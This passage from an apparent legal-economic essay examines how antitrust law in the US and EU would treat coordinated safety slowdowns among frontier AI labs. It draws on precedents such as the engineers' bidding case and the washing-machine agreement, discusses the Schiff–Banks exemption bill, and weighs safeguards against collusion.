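Another suit by AI customers suggests that proving harm will be a serious obstacle. In *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), ChatGPT users alleged that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI was anticompetitive and had injured them by restricting OpenAI to Microsoft's cloud, which held OpenAI back. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim in September 2026, but Microsoft failed to force the dispute into arbitration, as Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*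 reports. The arbitration ruling may not help the *Buist* plaintiffs much against OpenAI, which has long included an arbitration clause in its contracts with consumers.

### Europe's rule for public announcements

European regulators have dealt with public signalling more directly. From 2009 the big container shipping lines announced price increases on their websites and in the trade press, usually three to five weeks before they were due to take effect. The lines gave only the amount of the increase, such as a few hundred dollars per container, not the full price. The announcements weren't binding, and some lines postponed or changed an increase after seeing what others had announced. The European Commission was concerned that the announcements gave customers very little information while letting the lines test each other's intentions without risk, much as American airlines had done with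 their future fares.

The Commission didn't prove an infringement or impose a fine. Instead, in July 2016 it accepted commitments from fourteen lines, which took effect that December and lasted three years:

- The lines stopped announcing increases as bare amounts or percentages.
- Any price they announced had to include at least the five main elements of the total, among them the base rate and fuel charges.
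- They could not announce a price more than 31 days before it took effect.
- An announced price was a maximum while it was valid. A line could charge less but not more.

The last commitment is the cleverest because a shipping line that announced a high price in the hope that others would follow had to be ready to charge it, but could still cut it to win a customer. The equivalent for an AI lab would be to promise a model by 1 March at the latest and remain free to launch earlier. Customers could plan around the date, but rivals could not count on the lab waiting until then.

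Safety commitments usually work the other way round. A lab that says it won't train a larger model before January, or won't release one until it has passed certain tests, gives an earliest date. That promise is of little use to customers but very useful to rivals, so it looks suspicious by the standard of the shipping case. But the Commission was judging announcements whose only audience was customers and competitors. People who will never buy a subscription also have an interest in knowing when a lab will train its next model, and it is hard to hold a lab to a private promise.

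The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors describe a situation closer to the events of 12 September. A company that makes a genuinely public announcement is usually not engaging in a concerted practice. But the Commission doesn't rule out a concerted practice when competitors respond with public announcements of their own, because they can reach a common understanding this way. Amodei's rivals responded within a day. A European regulator would still have to show that the companies then acted on a common understanding, but it could investigate without waiting for subscribers to prove that they had lost money.

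## Telling safety restraint from collusion

If anyone proves, in *Buist v. Anthropic* or a later case, that the labs agreed to slow down, the labs will reply that they did it for safety. American judges have seldom accepted similar arguments. European law has a formal exception that might cover a slowdown, but the labs would have to prove that they qualify.

### The engineers who would not bid

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members, including some 12,000 consultants who designed bridges, airports and factories. Its code of ethics forbade members to quote a price, in dollars or days of work, before a client had chosen an engineer. The client had to choose on reputation and then negotiate the fee. If the talks failed, the client could move on to another engineer, but could not collect prices from several engineers and compare them before choosing.

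The Justice Department sued in 1972, and the Society defended the ban as a safety measure. Engineers' fees came to about 5% of construction costs, but their designs determined most of the rest. The Society argued that an engineer who won a job with a very low bid would be tempted to spend too little time on the design, and that people could die as a result.

The trial judge made no finding on whether this was true, and in 1978 the Supreme Court held that he didn't need to. Under the rule of reason, a court asks only how a restraint affects competition. Justice Stevens wrote that the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition improves everything a buyer bargains for, including safety, and that judges may not question that assumption for a particular industry. Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people, so an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal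 of the statute". Arguments that an industry would do better without competition are "properly addressed to Congress".

Under the ruling, each engineer could still refuse to bid, and the profession could adopt ethical rules that regulated competition without suppressing it. The Court also noted that the bidding ban applied equally to simple and complicated projects, and to inexperienced and sophisticated clients. On this reasoning, labs could probably agree not to exaggerate how safe their models are. A pause on all large models, whether or not they had failed a test, would be as indiscriminate as that ban.

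### Harm to people who are not customers

The labs' best answer is that competition can't make AI safer in the way it can make bridges safer. A client who buys a bridge owns it and may have to pay if it collapses, so has good reason to hire a careful engineer. A chatbot subscriber bears almost none of the damage if the same model helps a stranger build a weapon.

Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $10 a year per subscriber and prevents $50 of expected damage. If that damage would be spread across billions of people, each subscriber's share is a tiny fraction of a cent. A rival that skips the safeguard can charge $10 less and win the customer, even though the world is $40 worse off overall. Economists call such damage an externality, and competition does nothing to reduce it.

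This is a good economic argument, but it is weaker in court. Collapsing buildings also injure passers-by, and Stevens's opinion expressly mentioned harm to the public at large. Passers-by rely on building codes, licensing and lawsuits for protection, and the labs can fairly say that AI has much less of all three. The Court would answer that Congress should supply those protections.

Later cases had similar outcomes. The Washington defence lawyers who stopped taking cases in 1983 could argue that better-paid counsel would benefit their poor clients, but they lost. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), about limits on benefits for college athletes, a unanimous Court said it had regularly refused special treatment for restraints that serve "uniquely important social objectives beyond enhancing competition".

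The labs' most useful precedent is probably *United States v. Brown University* (1993). MIT and the Ivy League universities had agreed to give financial aid only according to need, and had compared their offers to students admitted by more than one of them. An appeals court told the trial judge to look more closely at MIT's claim that the agreement opened the universities to poorer students. But the case settled before the judge could do so, the appeals court covers only a few eastern states, and its decision predates *Alston*.

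### A restraint that serves something else

Courts are more lenient toward a restraint that forms a small part of a larger, lawful project. The idea goes back to *Addyston Pipe* (1898), in which William Howard Taft, then an appeals judge, called such restraints ancillary. For example, a baker who sells her shop might promise not to open another across the road. The promise limits competition, but without it nobody would pay much for the shop. Taft would uphold such a restraint if it went no further than the main transaction required.

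The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit applied a similar test in *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021). AMN, which supplies travelling nurses to hospitals, passed some assignments to Aya on condition that Aya did not poach its staff. The court found the condition ancillary because it let AMN use a rival's nurses without risking the loss of its own, so the court judged it under the rule of reason.

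Many safety agreements could meet this test. For example, two labs testing each other's unreleased models could agree to keep the results from their product teams, or to delay a model's release until its developer had fixed a flaw the other lab found. Neither lab would give a rival access to its models without some such promise. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but only on models already on sale. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the labs may have limited it to those models because they feared regulators.

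A pause is much harder to defend as an ancillary restraint, because its whole purpose is to slow development and it serves no larger project. The labs might attach it to a joint study of some hazard, but a judge would ask whether the study needed the pause, and labs can usually study a hazard while they train other models. Even if the pause counted as ancillary, the court would apply the rule of reason, and the labs would still need to show a benefit to competition. If customers can't tell safe models from dangerous ones, a trusted common test might provide that benefit by helping careful labs win business, but this would justify only the test, not the pause.

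### Europe's exception

The European Union wrote its exception into the treaty. Under Article 101(3), companies may keep an agreement that restricts competition if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to that benefit.
- The companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

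The European Commission has accepted a limit on product quality under this rule. In 1999 it approved an agreement among the makers of nearly all the washing machines sold in Europe to stop making and importing the least efficient ones. Customers lost some cheap models, but the Commission estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra purchase cost. It wrote that these benefits would have been enough even if individual buyers had gained nothing. Buyers also saved on electricity, so the Commission did not have to rely on the benefits to other people alone.

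The Commission's 2023 guidelines are stricter. They count a restriction's benefits to society only if the customers it harms are among those who benefit, and only if the benefit makes up for what those customers lose. The labs could probably meet the first condition, because nearly every AI customer would be among the victims of a global catastrophe. The second is harder to meet. In the two-lab model, customers lost 1 from a complete freeze, which was worthwhile overall if it prevented outside harm of more than 2/3. The European test ignores the labs' gain and the safety of people who aren't customers. If one in eight of the people at risk is a customer, and the harm would fall on everyone equally, the freeze must prevent harm of 8, or twelve times as much. A freeze that averted a credible threat of extinction would still pass, but one that prevented a costly botnet might not.

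The labs would also have to show that nothing milder would work, which is difficult if they haven't tried an independent tester or a short waiting period. The last condition may be easier to meet than it looks, because the guidelines allow a temporary loss of competition that has no effect once it ends. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and they bear the burden of proof if the Commission disagrees. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021), an early article on cooperation between AI developers, suggests ways to reduce the tension with EU competition law and does not treat the conflict as unavoidable.

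### What each explanation predicts

Courts care about motives mainly because motives help to predict effects. People who have to decide whether to trust a restraint, such as regulators and customers, can also work in the other direction and ask which features each motive would produce:

| Question | If safety explains the restraint | If softer competition explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the limit? | Where tests find danger, even if that is far above today's models | Just below the level that competition would soon reach |
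| What triggers and lifts it? | A failed test triggers it, and a fix lifts it | Costly rivalry triggers it, and it outlasts the fix |
| Who decides? | Somebody with no stake in the labs' profits | The labs, or somebody they can replace |
| Does it cover internal models? | Yes, as soon as they are dangerous | Only if they speed up the next product |
| Can newcomers join on equal terms? | Yes, and they may catch up with the leaders | They must hold back too, but from further behind |
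| Where does the saved money go? | Largely to testing, monitoring and security | To profit, or to rivalry that the limit doesn't cover |
| What happens to gross margins? | They narrow if safeguards add to the cost of serving customers | They widen |

A colluding group wants newcomers to accept its limit, since an outsider who ignores it can take the group's customers, but it also wants them to stay behind the leaders. An offer of membership is therefore weak evidence that an agreement is about safety. A regulator should check whether a small lab that joins may grow until it reaches the same limit as the leaders.

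The condition for lifting a limit is probably the most informative feature of a pact, because it can be checked against events. Suppose that 80% of sincere pacts and 20% of collusive ones lift the limit within a month of the safety problem being fixed. An observer who started at even odds should then put the chance that a pact is sincere at 80% if it lifted the limit within that month, and at 20% if it did not. A chief executive's speech about danger is much weaker evidence, because both sincere and colluding labs would give one.

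Margins are evidence of a restraint's effects but not of the labs' motives, because even a ceiling adopted entirely for safety can widen them. If margins widened while the other rows favoured safety, the right response would be to redesign the restraint, with no need to accuse the labs of lying.

### The proposals on record

The published proposals look more like safety measures than a cartel when judged by the table. Alaga and Schuett's pause and Pachocki's limits both end when labs meet a safety goal. Amodei's waiting period restricts internal use but not sales, whereas a group that wanted to keep products off the market would restrict sales instead. He would also give a government agency a say in how long the wait lasts, and he says Anthropic favours exemptions for smaller companies.

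Each proposal also has a feature that should worry a regulator. Amodei's wait ends after a fixed number of days whether or not anyone has made the model safer, unless the agency steps in. Alaga and Schuett's pause could spread to harmless models if evaluators define "similar" broadly. Pachocki has not said who would decide whether a lab had met its milestone. If the labs decided, they could keep a limit in place for as long as it suited them. Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body would have the same problem if its funding and staff came from the labs.

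Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that start-ups and smaller companies are not members of the Frontier Model Forum, the existing channel for cooperation. Their absence matters little while members only exchange warnings about security flaws, but it would matter a great deal if members negotiated limits there.

There is hardly any evidence for the last two rows. Anthropic used its recent delay partly to fix security flaws, but it isn't clear how much money the delay saved or where the rest of the savings went. No joint ceiling has taken effect, so nobody can compare margins before and after one. It is also easy to write a proposal that sounds independent and open, and people who have taken legal advice know which features look bad.

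A regulator could ask each lab to confidentially file its planned training budgets, launch dates and margins before any restraint begins. Without that baseline, a later investigator would have to guess what the labs would have done otherwise, as the *Buist* plaintiffs already do.

### Who wants to give permission

Since judges would probably reject a safety defence, the labs and their supporters have asked Congress and the antitrust agencies for permission. Felstead wants that permission to be narrow and rejects a general exemption, because he thinks antitrust law is right to distrust agreements among competitors. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts already judge joint research projects by the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount, but the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend it to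 allow such restrictions if they demonstrably reduce a risk and go through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The permission might apply only after specific triggers, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability.

In the Just Security article, Schnabel and Crane, who drafted an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, argue that fear of antitrust law is already doing damage. Their main example is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. American labs have accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Each lab sees only part of the pattern in account details and network addresses, but Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that, because of antitrust concerns, its members had not even discussed how to counter distillation.

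Schnabel and Crane also describe a case closer to a slowdown. A recent executive order asks for a voluntary 30-day government review before a new frontier model goes on sale. Several labs might be willing to allow more time if their rivals did too, but could not safely agree to do so. The example is sympathetic because the extra time would go to government testers. But such an agreement would also coordinate releases, and the labs would gain from the delay even if the testers found nothing.

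Their preferred remedy is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks introduced on 23 July. It would let companies exchange information about six kinds of risk, including help with weapons, loss of human control and AI that dangerously improves itself. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI if they first send the Justice Department a written notice of the risk and the restriction's scope. In court, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serving any other purpose.

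Supporters of the bill also argue that if companies can coordinate without legal risk, they "lose the excuse for staying silent", as Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said in a press release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

Schnabel and Crane think its safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, but the text is looser than that on joint delays:

- The labs have to give notice but need not wait for approval, so they could start the delay the same day.
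- The clause that rules out price fixing, market division and boycotts refers only to the exchange of information. The requirement of an exclusive safety purpose should still catch a price agreement, but the drafters could easily have said so.
- The notices stay secret, so customers might never learn why a model was late.
- The exemption has no expiry date, and a delay needs no end date.
- If the labs prove their purpose, the government can stop a delay only by showing that it would probably increase AI security risks overall. It could not object that the delay cost customers far more than it was worth.

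The last point matters most because it removes any weighing of harms against benefits. A sincere two-year freeze would be lawful under the bill even if it made a disaster only very slightly less likely.

### Who does not

Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse, but their article offers a way for labs to structure safety talks without an exemption until Washington provides better leadership.

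Three days after Amodei published his plan, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would protect established companies from challengers. He stressed that this was his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic.

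Ferguson's worry about combining an antitrust exemption with regulation makes economic sense. The exemption lets the leading labs hold back together, and regulation that is costly for small firms keeps out rivals who would take advantage of that restraint. Either measure alone protects the leading labs much less. But the argument doesn't apply to rules that exempt small developers.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar charge from the administration (a moat is whatever protects a business from challengers). According to the article, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That goes well beyond the waiver Amodei had publicly requested. Labs could compare test methods under a narrow waiver, but they would need a much broader one to agree on a pace of development.

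Some American officials have been less hostile. In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was thinking about how to balance a strong AI industry against the risk of collusion. A top American official later said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether such work was a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

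As that title indicates, Europe's top antitrust enforcer sees competition as part of the protection against AI risk. Competition gives customers an alternative to a careless lab and keeps any single company from controlling a very powerful technology. But more labs also means more chances for an accident. If each lab independently has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of four labs causes one is nearly 8%, even before competition tempts any of them to cut corners. Which effect is larger depends on whether the main danger is an accident or a concentration of power.

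The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, seems more worried about accidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, reports that she plans to convene the labs to discuss how public authorities can help them pace frontier AI development. She and her antitrust chief could both get what they want if public authorities set the pace and the labs kept competing within it.

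The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another thought direct regulation of AI would be better than any antitrust reform. At least one was open to an exemption and thought explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would start a slippery slope.

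The sharpest answer, which relied on the engineers' case, was that even telling the agencies to permit "genuine" safety cooperation invites them to weigh lost competition against a different kind of benefit. The Supreme Court has arguably forbidden such weighing, and the agencies have no expertise in it. If they did it for AI safety, other industries would soon ask them to do it for their own good causes. This is a persuasive objection to asking antitrust officials to decide how dangerous a model is, but it does not apply to a legislature, whose job includes weighing safety against cheaper or better products.

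### Guidelines that nobody has replaced

In 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department published general guidelines for American companies on working with competitors, including which collaborations the agencies would ordinarily leave alone. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them outdated. Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained that the agencies had not even hinted at a replacement.

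The agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on 23 February 2026, with comments due by 24 April (Abbott, 2026, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*). Several respondents asked for a section on AI safety. The agencies had issued nothing on the subject by August, and the Chamber's panel was still asking for guidance in November.

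The old guidelines would not have protected a pause much. Their general safe zone covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market, and a second covered joint research if at least three independent rivals could do comparable work. The four labs in *Buist* have far more than 20% of the market, and a pause by all of them might not leave three comparable rivals. Neither safe zone protected agreements that are illegal per se. New guidelines could be more useful if they specified when a pause after a failed test would qualify for the rule of reason.

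A lab can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the Department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. These reviews often take months, but during the pandemic the agencies promised answers within seven days. In July 2020 the Department cleared a plan by six drug companies to share information about factories and supplies for antibody treatments, without discussing prices. Those companies wanted to produce more, whereas a safety coalition would be asking to produce less. According to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, practising lawyers see more scope in existing law than the argument over a waiver suggests.

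Private plaintiffs can still sue despite a letter or a guideline, and Felstead adds that state attorneys general need not follow federal enforcers' decisions. A lab that wants certainty therefore needs a statute.

### Six safeguards

The main safeguards under discussion do different things to collusion and to safety:

| Safeguard | Effect on collusion | Effect on safety | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
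| Limits set by law | Labs no longer need to agree, though competition still softens | Strong, since the law also binds unwilling labs | Slow to change, and labs will lobby over the level |
| Independent trigger | Labs can't time a pause to suit their profits | Ties the pause to an actual danger | The tester may depend on the labs for money or access |
| Filtered information | Hides budgets, schedules and customers from rivals | Little loss if urgent hazards still get through | Rivals still learn that everyone is complying |
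| Government observer | Discourages side deals at official meetings | Officials hear of dangers early | Can't hear private conversations |
| Expiry date | Limits how long any collusion lasts | May end protection too early | Gives labs a reason to cheat near the end |
| Ban on discussing price or launch plans | Makes it harder for restraint to spread to prices | Almost no loss | Does not restore competition on capability |

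Limits set by law do the most for safety, which is why the AI Futures Project has proposed pacing through domestic regulation. But customers still lose the better models that these limits rule out. To reduce this loss, a legislature has to narrow the limits, for example by applying them only to models that fail a test.

Filtering works best for information that rivals want but safety work doesn't require. Banning discussion of prices doesn't hinder safety work, but banning discussion of launch plans is harder, because a joint delay is a launch plan. The labs could separately tell an agency their dates, and the agency could announce only the earliest day on which any of them may launch.

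An expiry date can also encourage cheating. Suppose the labs in the two-lab model keep to a ceiling only because each fears that cheating would restart the race. If both know that the ceiling ends in December, neither loses anything by cheating in the last quarter. Both will therefore cheat then, which removes the reason to comply in the quarter before, and so on back to the start. Real firms rarely reason this strictly, but a fixed end does weaken a restraint that depends only on such threats.

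A review that may renew the restraint is safer than a fixed end date. If the labs need one quarter to detect cheating and have a discount factor of 0.97, restraint lasts as long as they think the chance of renewal each quarter is at least 62%. If detection takes two quarters, they must think the chance is at least 80%. Fines for cheating would remove most of the problem because they don't depend on the labs' future cooperation.

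Expiry dates also give legislators a reason to check how an exemption has worked. After the *Brown* case, Congress let universities agree on common principles for financial aid if they ignored applicants' finances in admissions. It renewed the exemption several times, then let it lapse in 2022. That year students sued a group of leading universities, claiming that the universities had considered some applicants' finances and so had never qualified for the exemption. By 2025 a dozen of the universities had settled for about $320 million in total while denying wrongdoing. Conditions on an exemption are more useful when private plaintiffs can enforce them, rather than only an agency.

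The US Defense Production Act of 1950 already contains an exemption with several of these safeguards. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Officials chair the meetings, the antitrust agencies may attend, and a full transcript is kept. Each agreement expires after five years unless renewed. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Five years is far too long for AI, but the rest of the procedure would suit a safety coalition well.

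The Schiff–Banks bill offers much less. It requires each company to have internal controls on the information it receives, which is a weak filter, and requires the labs to notify the Justice Department. It provides no independent trigger, observer or expiry date. An earlier House version, published in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would at least have also sent the notices to the FTC.

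Congress could fix most of these problems without making a justified pause much harder. It could require an outside tester to confirm the danger, end each delay after perhaps 90 days unless the tester confirmed the danger again, extend the ban on price fixing to joint delays, and publish each notice when the delay ends. Labs whose purpose was safety would lose very little, while a lab that wanted a long, quiet break from competition would have reason to object. The labs' response to these amendments would therefore be useful evidence of their purpose.
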